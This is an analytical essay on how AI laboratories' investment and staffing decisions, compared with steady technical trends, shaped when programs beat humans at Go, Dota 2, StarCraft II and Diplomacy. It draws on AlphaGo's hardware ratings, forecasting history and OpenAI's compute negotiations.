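# How developers' investment decisions shaped the timing of AI's game victories

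## What does it mean to say that a laboratory's decision set the date?

Between 2016 and 2022, computer programs reached the level of top human players, or came close, in four games where people had long been stronger. Google's DeepMind built programs for the board game Go and the video game StarCraft II, OpenAI for the video game Dota 2, and Meta's research arm for the board game Diplomacy. Forecasters often use results like these to judge how fast artificial intelligence is advancing, so it matters why they came when they did.

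Go is the puzzling case. In July 2014, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, go*, rated the best programs on the full-sized board as strong amateurs and expected them to match the human grand masters "eventually". Eighteen months later, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, reported that DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten a professional, which people had thought was at least a decade away. Perhaps the programs had been improving steadily and the pessimists had misread the trend. Or perhaps the trend was a poor guide, because what changed was that a rich company decided to try.

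### The four games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to occupy territory and surround each other's stones. Silver and colleagues estimate that a player has about 250 legal moves per turn and that a game lasts about 150 moves, which gives about 10^360 possible sequences of play. The same calculation for chess gives about 10^123. AlphaGo first beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) calls Lee the best player of the last decade.

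Dota 2 is played by two teams of five. Each player controls one hero on a mostly hidden map, and a team wins by destroying a structure in the enemy's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that a game lasts about 45 minutes and requires some 20,000 decisions from the program. The paper's system, OpenAI Five, beat the reigning world champions 2–0, although the match allowed only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out a few items.

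StarCraft II is a real-time war game in which each player runs an economy and commands an army with limited knowledge of what the opponent is doing. According to DeepMind's paper *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, no earlier program had come close to the skill of the top players. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) announced a program that had reached Grandmaster, the top league on the official game server, and ranked above 99.8% of active players.

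Diplomacy has seven players, who compete for supply centres on a map. Before every turn they negotiate privately in pairs, and then all move at once. Their promises are not binding. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues entered their program Cicero anonymously in an online league, where it scored more than twice the human average (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022).

| Game | Milestone | Date | Laboratory | Opponent |
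|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | AlphaGo wins a match 4–1 | 9–15 March 2016 | DeepMind | Lee Sedol |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five wins a match 2–0 | 13 April 2019 | OpenAI | OG, the world champions |
| StarCraft II | AlphaStar reaches Grandmaster | Announced 30 October 2019 | DeepMind | Ranked players on the official server |
| Diplomacy | Cicero finishes in the top 10% of those who played more than one game | 19 August–13 October 2022 | Meta | 82 people in an online league |

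A milestone here means a publicly recognised result, but one can choose which result to recognise. For Go, one could choose the Fan Hui match of October 2015 or the Ke Jie match 19 months later. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* records that AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, in May 2017. For StarCraft II, one could choose January 2019, when an early version of AlphaStar, with looser limits on what it could see and how fast it could act, beat the professionals TLO and MaNa, as Packt Hub reported. Cicero never played a match against a champion. It played in a league with five-minute negotiations and came second among the 19 participants with five or more games. Because the choice of milestone is this loose, the dates can support arguments about differences of several years but not of a few months.

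### Two readings of the dates

On one reading, programs get stronger every year as chips get cheaper and methods improve, while the human level stays roughly the same, so the date of a victory is simply when programs overtake human players. Whichever laboratory is working on the game at that time gets the publicity. On this reading, if DeepMind had never worked on Go, another group would have won soon afterwards.

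A fair amount of evidence supports this view. AlphaGo's designers built on a search method and on techniques for predicting expert moves that other Go programmers already used. Some inputs to AI also grow smoothly. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) call the growth of computing power in the field "astonishingly regular".

On the other reading, AI reaches the human level only when somebody pays for it. Small teams make small gains, and a trend line through those gains shows only what small teams can do. Then a company puts a large staff and a data centre on the problem, and the record jumps. Dota 2 fits this reading well. Berner and colleagues say their key ingredient was scaling existing learning systems to an unprecedented size, with thousands of graphics processors running for months. If the methods already existed, the missing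 piece was someone willing to pay to run them at that scale.

A forecaster who accepts the trend reading needs only a good history of scores, while one who accepts the decision reading also needs to know what companies plan to spend and on what, which is much harder to find out. Without the laboratory in question, the victory would have come slightly later on the trend reading and years later on the decision reading. The correct reading may differ among the four games.

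### A model of the date

A small model makes the disagreement exact. Call the feasibility date the earliest date from which a well-resourced team could have succeeded with the methods and hardware then available. Call the commitment date the date on which a laboratory assigned serious staff and computing power to the goal. The build time is how long the project takes once it is both committed and feasible. Then:

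milestone date = the later of (feasibility date, commitment date) + build time

Slack is the time during which a milestone was feasible but nobody had seriously committed to it. It equals the commitment date minus the feasibility date when that number is positive, and zero otherwise.

Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that winning a game becomes feasible at the start of 2013. A laboratory commits to the project a year later and needs two years, so it wins at the start of 2016. The year between feasibility and commitment is slack. The laboratory would have won a year earlier if it had committed a year earlier. If the methods had matured in 2011, it would still have won in 2016, with three years of slack.

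If the same laboratory commits in 2010, it has to wait three years for the game to become feasible, and it wins in 2015. Committing in 2008 would only have lengthened the wait to five years. In this case, the date would change if methods or hardware advanced sooner, but not if the laboratory decided earlier.

"The laboratory's decision set the date" means that the commitment came after the feasibility date. On the trend reading, somebody always commits in time, so slack stays near zero and the milestone follows feasibility by one build time. This is compatible with laboratories making real decisions, provided they make them as soon as a game becomes feasible.

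Nobody observes the date when a milestone becomes feasible. Outsiders can see when it was reached and, with some digging, when the laboratory committed to it. Suppose a project begins in 2014 and succeeds in 2016. A winning system may have been feasible since 2013 and taken two years to build, which would mean a year of slack before the project began. Or it may have become feasible only in 2015, while the team was already at work, and taken one year from there, with no slack. The start and finish dates are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence about methods and hardware.

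The model also simplifies by treating the two dates as independent. A team that commits early may invent whatever was missing and so bring the feasibility date closer.

### What money changes

Money can end the slack by funding a project that nobody was funding before. It can also make the goal feasible sooner by paying for more hardware and more researchers than anyone had previously used. A feasibility date is therefore meaningful only for a given budget.

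In the invented game, a well-funded laboratory could have started successfully in 2013, but a pair of academics with one workstation might not have been able to until 2020. If only the academics tried, and they also needed two years, the win would come in 2022 instead of 2016. The slack is one year, but the years gained, meaning how much earlier the milestone came because of the concentrated effort, are six. These two quantities are easy to confuse, and a small slack does not show that the money made little difference.

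The hardware part of this effect can be roughly estimated. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. A common unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is a thousand trillion operations per second for one day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. Training OpenAI Five took 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days, or roughly 7 × 10^22 operations.

Sevilla and colleagues collected training-compute figures for 123 milestone systems. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, close to the pace at which chips improved. After 2010, it doubled about every six months. Starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, a group of systems needed 10 to 100 times more compute than the trend at the time, which the paper attributes to large corporations' larger budgets.

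Suppose the computing power that a fixed budget buys doubles every two years. A team that spends 100 times as much then has hardware that a team on the fixed budget would have to wait more than 13 years for. Spending ten times as much gives a lead of between six and seven years. These leads depend a great deal on who else is spending. The computing power used in the field doubled every six months, a rate that already included rising budgets, and against that rate the hundredfold jump gives a lead of only a little over three years.

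These figures cover only compute, and the jump is open to argument. Sevilla and colleagues chose which systems to count as large-scale by intuition, then justified the choice with a statistical threshold, and they say they are not confident in the distinction. Among record-setting systems alone, compute grew equally fast before and after September 2015. They also call the link to corporate budgets a presumption, although it's hard to think of who else could have paid.

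### Search, self-play and ratings

Whether more spending can produce a win in a particular game depends on how the programs work. The traditional method, tree search, lists the legal moves, the replies to each, and so on, then scores the positions at the ends of the branches. It beat the best humans at chess but failed at Go, partly because there were too many branches and partly because nobody could write a good rule for scoring a position.

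Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programmers adopted in the mid-2000s, uses statistics to get around the scoring problem. As Schaeffer and colleagues explain it, the program picks a position in its tree, plays random moves for both sides until the game ends, and records who won. It updates the win counts of every position on the path back to the current board, adds a position to the tree, and repeats. If the program wins 73% of the random games that follow move A and 54% of those that follow move B, A looks better. More computing power allows more simulated games, which makes the counts more reliable.

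AlphaGo added two neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. A policy network proposes promising moves and a value network estimates who is winning. In each simulation the program follows the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the policy network gave it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The bonus u shrinks with every visit, so the search starts with moves that have a high P and later favours those with good average results. AlphaGo evaluated a new position by combining the value network's estimate with the outcome of a quick simulated game.

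The value network learned from self-play, in which a program trains by playing against copies of itself. Self-play matters here because it turns computing power into training data without requiring more human games. A known flaw is that the program can cycle through the same strategies. In DeepMind's example of rock-paper-scissors, a program that learns only to beat its latest self will go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. To counter this, Berner and colleagues had OpenAI Five play a fifth of its games against older versions. For AlphaStar, DeepMind trained a league of programs, including some meant only to expose the main program's weaknesses.

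Bakhtin and colleagues note that in a finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, certain kinds of self-play will in theory reach an unbeatable strategy, given enough compute and a large enough model. Games that involve cooperation have no such guarantee, even with infinite compute, because the program may settle on habits that human partners don't share. In a version of Diplomacy without conversation, they found that a self-play method that was superhuman with two players did poorly among several humans. So a bigger budget alone could in principle have brought the Go victory forward, but Diplomacy also needed data from human games and a way to use it.

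To compare players, researchers mostly use Elo ratings, in which the difference between two scores predicts how often each player wins. In the standard formula a player who is D points ahead has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. An advantage of 230 points raises the stronger player's chance to 79%, the figure that Silver and colleagues quote, and they equate that advantage roughly with one amateur rank in Go.

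Ratings let forecasters extrapolate a trend by extending a line through past performance. If the best program is 1,150 points below the top humans and gains 230 points a year, it would catch up in five years. At 115 points a year, it would take ten. The forecast therefore depends heavily on which past years the forecaster uses. For Go, the choice would have mattered because progress varied greatly. Schaeffer and colleagues describe dramatic improvement after about 2005 and slower progress in the years just before 2014.

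Extending a line of this kind also means assuming that whatever drove past gains, including spending, will keep growing at the same rate. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, includes a warning about this. Its graph shows programs that ran on two-core laptops at an event in November 2014 alongside AlphaGo, which used 1,202 processors eleven months later.

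## Was Go beaten ahead of its trend, and what did DeepMind add?

Whether AlphaGo came early depends on what people could reasonably have expected of Go programs in 2014. They had a long record to judge from, because programmers had been writing Go programs since 1968. For most of that time the programs played very badly. AI Impacts estimates that they overtook human beginners before 1987 and then took another thirty years or more to overtake the best players. The early record is unreliable because programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no proper ratings.

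### Computer Go before 2014

Go players measure gaps in strength with handicap stones, which are free moves the weaker player gets at the start of the game. One stone makes up for roughly one amateur rank. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner down to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan up to about 7 dan. Professionals have a separate dan scale above that. In 1997, according to computer-go.info, three trainee professionals from Taiwan each gave 11 stones to Handtalk, the leading program of the day, and one of them still won. That puts Handtalk at about 6 kyu, the level of a decent club player.

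A handful of amateurs wrote the first Go programs. More people worked on them full time after about 1990, but between 2000 and 2006 faster processors hardly helped because the programs had no good way of using them. Monte Carlo tree search solved this problem in 2006 by letting many processors simulate games at once. Programs reached advanced amateur level by about 2012, then stopped improving for roughly three years.

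*Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) attributes most of the recent gains in Go programs to giving the search more knowledge about which moves look promising. It reports that Go programmers widely believed a lack of this knowledge had become the main limit on progress. Crazy Stone, one of the strongest commercial programs, used a large database of patterns from expert games and could predict an expert's move 35% of the time.

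Despite these stops and starts, Katja Grace described the improvements as forming a fairly smooth curve on the scale of years in a 2013 study of progress in Go, chess and several other areas. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Grace estimated how many Elo points a doubling of hardware added and attributed the rest of the improvement to better software. By this method, software contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware. Grace advised treating these figures as optimistic, partly because people pay more attention to problems where progress is fast. A curve that looks smooth over two decades can still include a three-year stall, which is a long time when predicting the date of a particular match.

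### Who expected ten more years?

Journalists still repeat the claim by Silver and colleagues that people had thought the win was at least a decade away. In November 2026, for example, 吳 told Taiwanese readers in *從擊敗棋王到攻克科學難題 DeepMind解密AI學習進化史* that academics had generally expected a win over the top professionals to take at least ten more years.

The AlphaGo paper cites three sources for this belief. Two date from 2000 and 2002, and anyone who said in 2002 that the win was at least ten years away was right. Only the third, a 2014 Wired article, is recent enough to make AlphaGo look early.

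Wired also published a forecast of about ten years from Rémi Coulom, the designer of Crazy Stone. He had helped to invent Monte Carlo tree search, so his opinion was informed, but it was one person's guess, made before anyone had published a deep neural network that played Go well.

Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Arizona State University, collected several much more optimistic forecasts in an essay after the Fan Hui match. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who writes the Go program Aya, extrapolated the trend in playing strength and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in 2015. Brundage counts that as one year off. Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that superhuman Go would take five years at most. Alex Champandard reported that game-AI experts had met about a year before the match and generally agreed that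 a concerted effort by Google, or a company like it, could speed up progress.

Brundage concluded that claims that everyone was surprised rested on cherry-picked opinions. That seems fair, but Brundage's own sample is no more scientific, because Brundage assembled it after the event, partly from remembered conversations. Bowling's answer was also a maximum, so a win in 2019 would have been just as consistent with it.

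Yamashita's forecast got the date nearly right, but it is not strong evidence for trend extrapolation, because Go programs did not improve as steadily as it predicted. They fell behind the trend line after 2012, and Brundage concedes that anyone who had redone the extrapolation in early 2015 would probably have predicted a later date. AlphaGo then made up the lost ground in one jump.

The experts in Champandard's report gave a condition rather than a year. They said somebody like Google would have to try, and Google was already trying.

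### How the project began

David Silver and Aja Huang apparently began work on Go at DeepMind in 2013. Both knew the subject well. Silver told Communications of the ACM that the idea of teaching computers to play had always been there. He had spent a few years in the games industry before taking a doctorate at the University of Alberta. Huang was a 6-dan amateur. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, for £400 million according to The Times Magazine. That price was for the whole company, so it doesn't show how much AlphaGo cost.

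A second effort started at Google Brain, another Google research group, where Ilya Sutskever wanted to recruit a master's student named Chris Maddison. Maddison later recounted Sutskever's argument to New Scientist, in an interview that reappears in TrustMeBro's *How an intern helped build the AI that shook the world* (2026). Sutskever reasoned that if an expert can look at a Go board and pick the best move in half a second, the brain's visual cortex has time for only about one round of processing. The ImageNet image-recognition contest had already shown that neural networks could imitate one such round, so a network should be able to learn to pick good Go moves without any search. Maddison was convinced, and joined as an intern in the summer of 2014.

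By December, Maddison and colleagues, including Huang, Sutskever and Silver, had trained a 12-layer network on games from KGS, an online Go server. It predicted the expert's move 55% of the time, about as often as Huang could. Without looking ahead, it won 97% of its games against GnuGo, an older program based on conventional search. It was also roughly even with Pachi, a good Monte Carlo program, when Pachi simulated 10,000 games per move, but won only 11% of games when Pachi simulated 100,000.

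The network's size made the difference, as a three-layer version with few filters won only 3.4% of its games against GnuGo. Sutskever and Vinod Nair had tried this approach in 2008 with a network that had one hidden layer. It matched the best move predictors of its time, with 34.6% accuracy, but was far too weak to play Go at a reasonable level. Deep networks made their leap in image recognition in 2012, so AlphaGo probably wasn't feasible much earlier. If DeepMind committed in 2013 or 2014, the slack between feasibility and commitment was at most two years.

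Researchers outside Google also saw the opportunity. In the same month, Clark and Storkey (2014), a two-person team at the University of Edinburgh, reported in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* that their smaller network predicted 44% of expert moves.

DeepMind stood out for how much it then expanded its team. Maddison told Haikara (2016), in *Google DeepMind's AlphaGo*, that the project had grown in two years from a small one to an industrial-scale one with many researchers and engineers. Counts of the team range from about 12 to 20, depending on who is included. Silver mentioned 15 in a video. The 2016 paper has 20 authors and credits 12 of them with designing and training the neural networks. Even a team of 12 was large for computer Go, and Brundage knew of no earlier program with a team of comparable size.

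### How AlphaGo learned and chose its moves

DeepMind built AlphaGo in stages, starting with the policy network. The team trained it on about 28 million positions from 160,000 KGS games, adjusting it each time to make the human's actual move more probable. This took three weeks on 50 graphics processors. The best version predicted 57% of expert moves, but in matches the team used a smaller, faster one that predicted 55.4%. That was barely better than the 55.2% Maddison and colleagues had reached a year earlier, in December 2014.

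Next, a copy of the policy network played 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. After each batch, training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. This took one day on 50 GPUs. The resulting network beat the original in more than 80% of games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi without using search, while Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move. The 2014 network had won 11% against Pachi at that setting.

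The third stage produced the value network, which judged positions. When DeepMind trained it on human games, the network memorised them, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then had the self-play network generate 30 million new games and took just one position from each. This made the two errors almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. Training took another week on the 50 GPUs.

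During a match, the search followed the Q + u rule down the tree until it reached a new position. There the value network gave an estimate v, between −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win. A much cruder policy, which needed two millionths of a second per move, then played the game out to a result z. The program scored the position as

V = (1 − λ)v + λz, with λ = 0.5

If the value network gave a mildly favourable 0.2 but the quick game ended in a loss, the score would be 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.4. As in any Monte Carlo tree search, the program then updated its statistics for the moves along the path and started again. When time ran out, it played the move it had visited most often.

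Dean (2026), who teaches AlphaGo in a course at Cornell, describes it in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* as an assembly of fairly standard pieces, most of them familiar to the students. DeepMind removed some of the pieces to measure how much they contributed. On one machine with eight GPUs, the full program had an Elo rating of 2890. Its rating fell to 2416 without the value network and to 2077 without the policy network. The value network was the piece that other Go programs lacked, and it added 474 points, or about two amateur ranks.

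### A thousand Elo points from the same program

DeepMind also ran AlphaGo on machines of very different sizes and published the ratings. The table below compares some of these ratings with those of two commercial rivals, each running on the best hardware it could use.

| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zen | 8 | 0 | 1888 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 1929 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 1 | 2181 |
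| AlphaGo | 48 | 2 | 2738 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 8 | 2890 |
| AlphaGo | 764 | 112 | 3079 |
| AlphaGo (the Fan Hui match) | 1,202 | 176 | 3140 |
| AlphaGo | 1,920 | 280 | 3168 |

Adding processors raised the same program's rating by nearly 1,000 points. Fan Hui was rated 2908, so AlphaGo was a strong amateur on one GPU and better than a professional on 280. Brundage emphasised this. Comparing the program that beat Fan Hui with Crazy Stone means comparing a program run in a data centre with one run on a good desktop computer, which credits DeepMind's methods with any strength that came from the extra hardware.

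In the table, hardware's apparent share of AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone depends on which single-machine version is used for comparison. The match configuration was 1,211 points above Crazy Stone. AlphaGo on a single GPU was 252 points above, about a fifth of that lead, so hardware seems to explain nearly all of it. But with eight GPUs, still in one machine, the lead was 961 points, or about four fifths of the total, and hardware seems to explain rather little.

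The second comparison looks more sensible. More than half of the total gain comes from adding the second GPU. With only one, both neural networks had to share it while 40 search threads waited for results, so the low rating may partly reflect this delay. Going from 2 GPUs to 280 added only 430 points, and the last step, from 176 to 280, added 28. The gains would not level off like this if the program had to rely on the cluster for its strength.

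It's also awkward to treat the GPUs as separate from the program. Crazy Stone and Zen ran without GPUs because they couldn't make use of them, just as Go programs before 2006 couldn't make use of faster processors. Part of DeepMind's achievement was building a Go program that could use GPUs to play better.

The cluster did matter for the match itself. AlphaGo on one machine, rated 2890, would have had an expected score of about 47% per game against Fan Hui. The cluster's rating of 3140 raises that to 79%, and raises the chance of winning five games in a row from about 2% to about 31%. These estimates are rough, because most of the ratings come from quick games between programs, and Maddison told the University of Toronto that it's hard to know whether such ratings are accurate until a human plays. Fan Hui did win two of the five informal games, which had shorter time limits. The published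 ratings also don't cover the version that, five months later, beat Lee Sedol, a much stronger player than Fan Hui.

### Adjusting for hardware, data and effort

In December 2015, before DeepMind announced AlphaGo, Brundage (2015) proposed in *Modeling Progress in AI* that researchers stop speaking of a single state of the art. The best result on an ordinary computer and the best result on the world's largest cluster are separate records, and each may have its own trend. The same applies to results obtained with more data or more human labour. To measure labour, Brundage suggested counting research years, weighted by quality, or using funding as a substitute, as clean energy researchers already did.

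By this reasoning, AlphaGo belongs in a separate record for large expert teams with huge machines, which had no earlier entries because previous Go programs came from small teams. The win was perhaps a few years early by the small teams' trend. But a forecaster should have allowed for a jump if somebody put far more people and hardware on the problem, so the jump alone doesn't prove that AI in general had sped up.

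Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, ran into the same difficulty with Atari video games. Brundage had correctly predicted that the best median score would reach 300 to 500% of a human tester's by the end of 2017; a system called Ape-X scored 434%. But Ape-X used an enormous amount of computing power. The best system with resources comparable to those of 2016 reached 223%, so by that measure the forecast failed. The Atari researcher Marc Bellemare told Brundage that such comparisons largely measure how many resources researchers have.

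For Go, the three adjustments differ greatly in size. The hardware adjustment is real, but smaller than the full range of AlphaGo's ratings suggests. The data adjustment is close to zero for human games, because others trained on much the same KGS games and could get them from a public collection. Only DeepMind had its 30 million self-play games, but these are better counted as a hardware advantage, since a computer had to play them.

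Effort is probably the largest of the three and certainly the hardest to correct for. Nobody knows how many Elo points an additional researcher adds, especially one who wrote a thesis on the subject. If any jump can be attributed afterwards to unusual effort, no result could ever count as ahead of the adjusted trend. Brundage more or less admits this when he says it isn't obvious whether AlphaGo beat such a trend, because hardly anybody was modelling one.

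### Darkforest and Zen

The best check on this is how other people were doing with the same ideas. Outsiders could see a breakthrough coming by December 2014, when an MIT Technology Review headline, as listed on the Chessprogramming wiki, said that neural networks "look set to thrash the best human Go players". Over the following year, two groups started working towards this.

*Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) describes darkforest, a Facebook program that the pair put on the KGS server at the end of August 2015. They trained its network to predict the next three moves instead of one. Training took about two weeks on four GPUs, or around 56 GPU-days, compared with about 1,450 for the three stages of AlphaGo's training. The network predicted 57% of expert moves, so two people had matched DeepMind's policy network with far less computing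 power.

The first version of darkforest ranked between 1 kyu and 1 dan. An improved network reached 3 dan, and with tree search added, the program held a steady 5 dan. It came third in a KGS tournament in January 2016. According to a footnote, it would have finished first if a time-management bug hadn't made it lose a game it was winning against Zen. An experimental version of Zen, reportedly also using neural networks, briefly ranked 7 dan that month.

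Darkforest's rapid rise is weaker evidence for the trend reading than it first appears, because darkforest was catching up with existing programs. It gained several ranks in a few months, and at that rate it would have reached professional level within the year. But Zen and Crazy Stone had both reached 6 dan on KGS before the neural networks arrived, and the best rank outside DeepMind had since risen by only one, to 7 dan.

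One rank is roughly 230 Elo points, which would put the experimental Zen at about 2,120. AlphaGo on a single machine was more than three ranks above that, and AlphaGo on its cluster was more than four. KGS ranks and DeepMind's ratings don't convert neatly, so these figures could easily be off by a rank. Even so, the gap is much larger than one would expect if DeepMind had only been first to a result that everyone was about to get.

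A shortage of GPUs can hardly be what kept darkforest at 5 dan. It ran on 44 GPUs to hold that rank and on 64 in the tournament, and Tian and Zhu put it on a par with Zen and Crazy Stone. AlphaGo, with eight GPUs, won 494 of its 495 games against other programs, including those two, though the processors and time limits differed and AlphaGo never played darkforest. Darkforest had no value network. Its search also waited for the neural network at every new position, which Tian and Zhu acknowledge is much slower than running the two in parallel, as AlphaGo did. A larger team can work on such problems at the same time.

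Tian and Zhu ended their paper with a list of things to try next, including ways to let the search improve the network and extra training in local tactics, where darkforest was weak. Facebook could have afforded to assign more people to that work. Darkforest also built on DeepMind's work, since it started from the network that Maddison and colleagues had published in 2014. If Google had never taken an interest in Go, Facebook's researchers would have had only Clark and Storkey's weaker network to build on.

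## What did laboratories commit to Dota 2, StarCraft II and Diplomacy?

Programmers had been writing Go programs for more than forty years before Google took an interest. Dota 2 had no comparable history. Its developer, Valve, supplied computer-controlled opponents that even Valve considered bad, and there was no series of research programs whose ratings a forecaster could have extrapolated. StarCraft and Diplomacy were in between. Academics and hobbyists had worked on both for years, but their programs were still well short of good human players when the large laboratories started working on the games.

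### How OpenAI chose Dota 2

OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman described how the team chose Dota 2 in Y Combinator's podcast *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), published three months after the project's first big win. The team had decided it wanted a hard game before it chose one. In November 2016 it went down the list of the most popular games on Twitch, a site where people watch others play. League of Legends came first, but it didn't run on Linux and had no API through which other software could read the state of the game and send commands. Dota 2 was the first game on the list that ran on Linux and had an API.

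Two people started work on Dota 2 in late December. Valve had coincidentally just released a second interface, specifically for writing bots, in the hope that outsiders would make better bots.

This is a rather mundane reason to choose a game. If League of Legends had run on Linux, the same people might well have spent the next two years on it, and Dota 2 might have had no milestone in 2019.

When OpenAI announced its 2019 victory at Dota 2, it said it had looked for a problem that existing methods couldn't solve, so that it would have to invent better ones. It expected to need ideas such as hierarchical reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, using a numerical reward, and the hierarchical kind also teaches it to break a long task into shorter ones.

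Rivalry played some part too. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Brockman testified that focusing on Dota 2 had been his own idea (Lopatto and Lawler, The Verge, 2026). He also said that DeepMind was working on something similar with a different game but "had nothing" yet, which contributed to OpenAI's decision not to release its technology. This explains the secrecy better than the choice of game. Microsoft executives, whose company was supplying OpenAI's computers, were guessing at the motive from outside. One thought that Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-chairman, wanted to beat human champions because DeepMind had done so. Another suspected that Musk wanted to show people why they should worry about AI.

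### Sixteen cores, then sixty thousand

OpenAI began with a simplified one-on-one version of Dota 2. Rafal Jozefowicz, who had played only three or four games but had watched more than a thousand hours, spent about three months writing a bot by hand. Jakub Pachocki then tried reinforcement learning, and within a week or two of engineering, a bot trained this way was beating the hand-written one.

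Brockman said in court that Pachocki's first bot trained on 16 processor cores, that every week the team doubled the cores and the bot became twice as good, and that the team kept expecting this to stop but it never did. This can't be literally true of the whole project. Weekly doubling would take only about three months to get from 16 cores to the 60,000 that OpenAI eventually used for the duel, but about five months passed between March 2017, when the first learned agent was already beating bots, and the public match in August. "Twice as good" also has no obvious meaning for a game-playing program.

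Brockman's account from 2017 is more complicated and probably more reliable, because he gave it soon after the event, with no lawsuit in progress. The bot's rating, which the team kept on the office wall, rose in an almost straight line. Some of the gains came from training the same bot for longer, but many came from new ideas, extra inputs and removing parts that turned out to be unnecessary. His colleague Szymon Sidor said that scaling up existing algorithms was usually the fastest way to improve, and that the work people would think of as machine-learning science took perhaps a few person-weeks. Nearly all the other work was engineering. The team had about ten people.

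Even the people watching that smooth line couldn't tell when the bot would beat a professional. Four weeks before The International, the annual world championship, it beat the team's semi-professional tester for the first time, then lost a run of games. Before the event, Brockman put the odds of success at 50/50.

During the week of the championship, the bot beat one strong player 3–0, then lost a game to the professional Pajkatt, who bought an item early, a tactic the bot had never encountered. The team added that purchase to the training games and modified the running experiment overnight. Two days later, the new version had begun taking needless damage at the start of games, apparently to lure opponents into attacking. Three hours before a match against one of the world's best players, an engineer combined the two versions so that the older one played the opening and the newer one took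 over. The combined version won all three games. On 11 August 2017, the bot beat Danil "Dendi" Ishutin on stage.

However, after the show OpenAI let the public play the bot on about 50 computers, and people quickly found ways to exploit it and win.

### What OpenAI asked for and what it used

OpenAI was then a non-profit that relied on donations, so it needed cheap computing. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, reports that Amazon had supplied OpenAI with $50 million of computing for $10 million. In 2016 OpenAI moved to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*, OpenAI got $60 million of services for $10 million and paid $0.24 per GPU-hour, against a list price of $1.15. Microsoft had expected to lose $15 million on the deal over three years, but OpenAI was using up the allowance twice as fast as planned.

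In June 2017 Musk called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and asked for 10,000 servers with the latest GPUs. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers that appears in PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2?*, Nadella agreed to provide more discounted computing. GeekWire reports only that Nadella promised to discuss it internally, and that Microsoft turned down a formal request two months later. The accounts could both be true if Microsoft helped with the duel, which did run on Azure, but refused to pay for the work that followed.

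OpenAI next took on the full five-a-side game. Altman told Nadella that it would need roughly $300 million of computing at list prices. Microsoft's cloud executives worked out that the deal would cost them about $150 million and called it a non-starter. Altman then suggested a partnership with Xbox, Microsoft's games division, which was interested but wouldn't cover the extra $35–50 million in credits. OpenAI instead rented cloud machines for the project from Google, which owned DeepMind.

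At $1.15 an hour, the $300 million would pay for about 260 million GPU-hours, or 30,000 GPUs running for a year. Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five trained for 180 days in total, with at most 1,536 GPUs updating its network at any time. Even if all 1,536 had run throughout, that would be 6.6 million GPU-hours, or less than $8 million at the same price. The true bill was certainly higher, because this estimate leaves out the processors that ran the game, the GPUs that chose the moves, all the side experiments and the salaries. Newer GPUs also cost more per hour. But these additions are unlikely to bring the total close to $300 million, so Microsoft's refusal probably mattered less than the size of the request suggests.

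### Why scale was enough

The Dota 2 system that OpenAI described in June 2018 ran on 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores, and played 180 years' worth of games against itself each day. It learned with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard method that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected, and limits how much each update can change the program. OpenAI wrote that this worked without fundamental advances, "contrary to our own expectations".

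The team had expected trouble because actions in Dota 2 can affect the outcome many minutes later. Reinforcement learning usually handles delay with a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1. A reward n steps in the future counts for γⁿ of its value. OpenAI Five acted 7.5 times a second, so a reward lost half its weight after about 350 steps, or 46 seconds, with γ = 0.998, and after five minutes with γ = 0.9997. In the paper that introduced the training method, the longest time a reward took to lose half its weight was half a second.

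Many researchers, OpenAI's included, believed that a program couldn't learn over such long delays without some new technique. Berner and colleagues tested this by taking a skilled version of OpenAI Five and continuing its training with longer and longer horizons, where the horizon is

H = T / (1 − γ)

and T is the 0.133 seconds between actions. The program kept improving up to the longest horizons they tried, between 6 and 12 minutes, although the gains shrank.

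OpenAI's Dota 2 program had a good deal of human help. Its reward covered kills, deaths and resources as well as victory. In the one-on-one version of the game, training was about ten times slower when OpenAI rewarded only winning and losing. People also wrote the rules by which the program bought items and controlled the courier that delivers them. Scale was enough once engineers who knew the game had set up the problem well.

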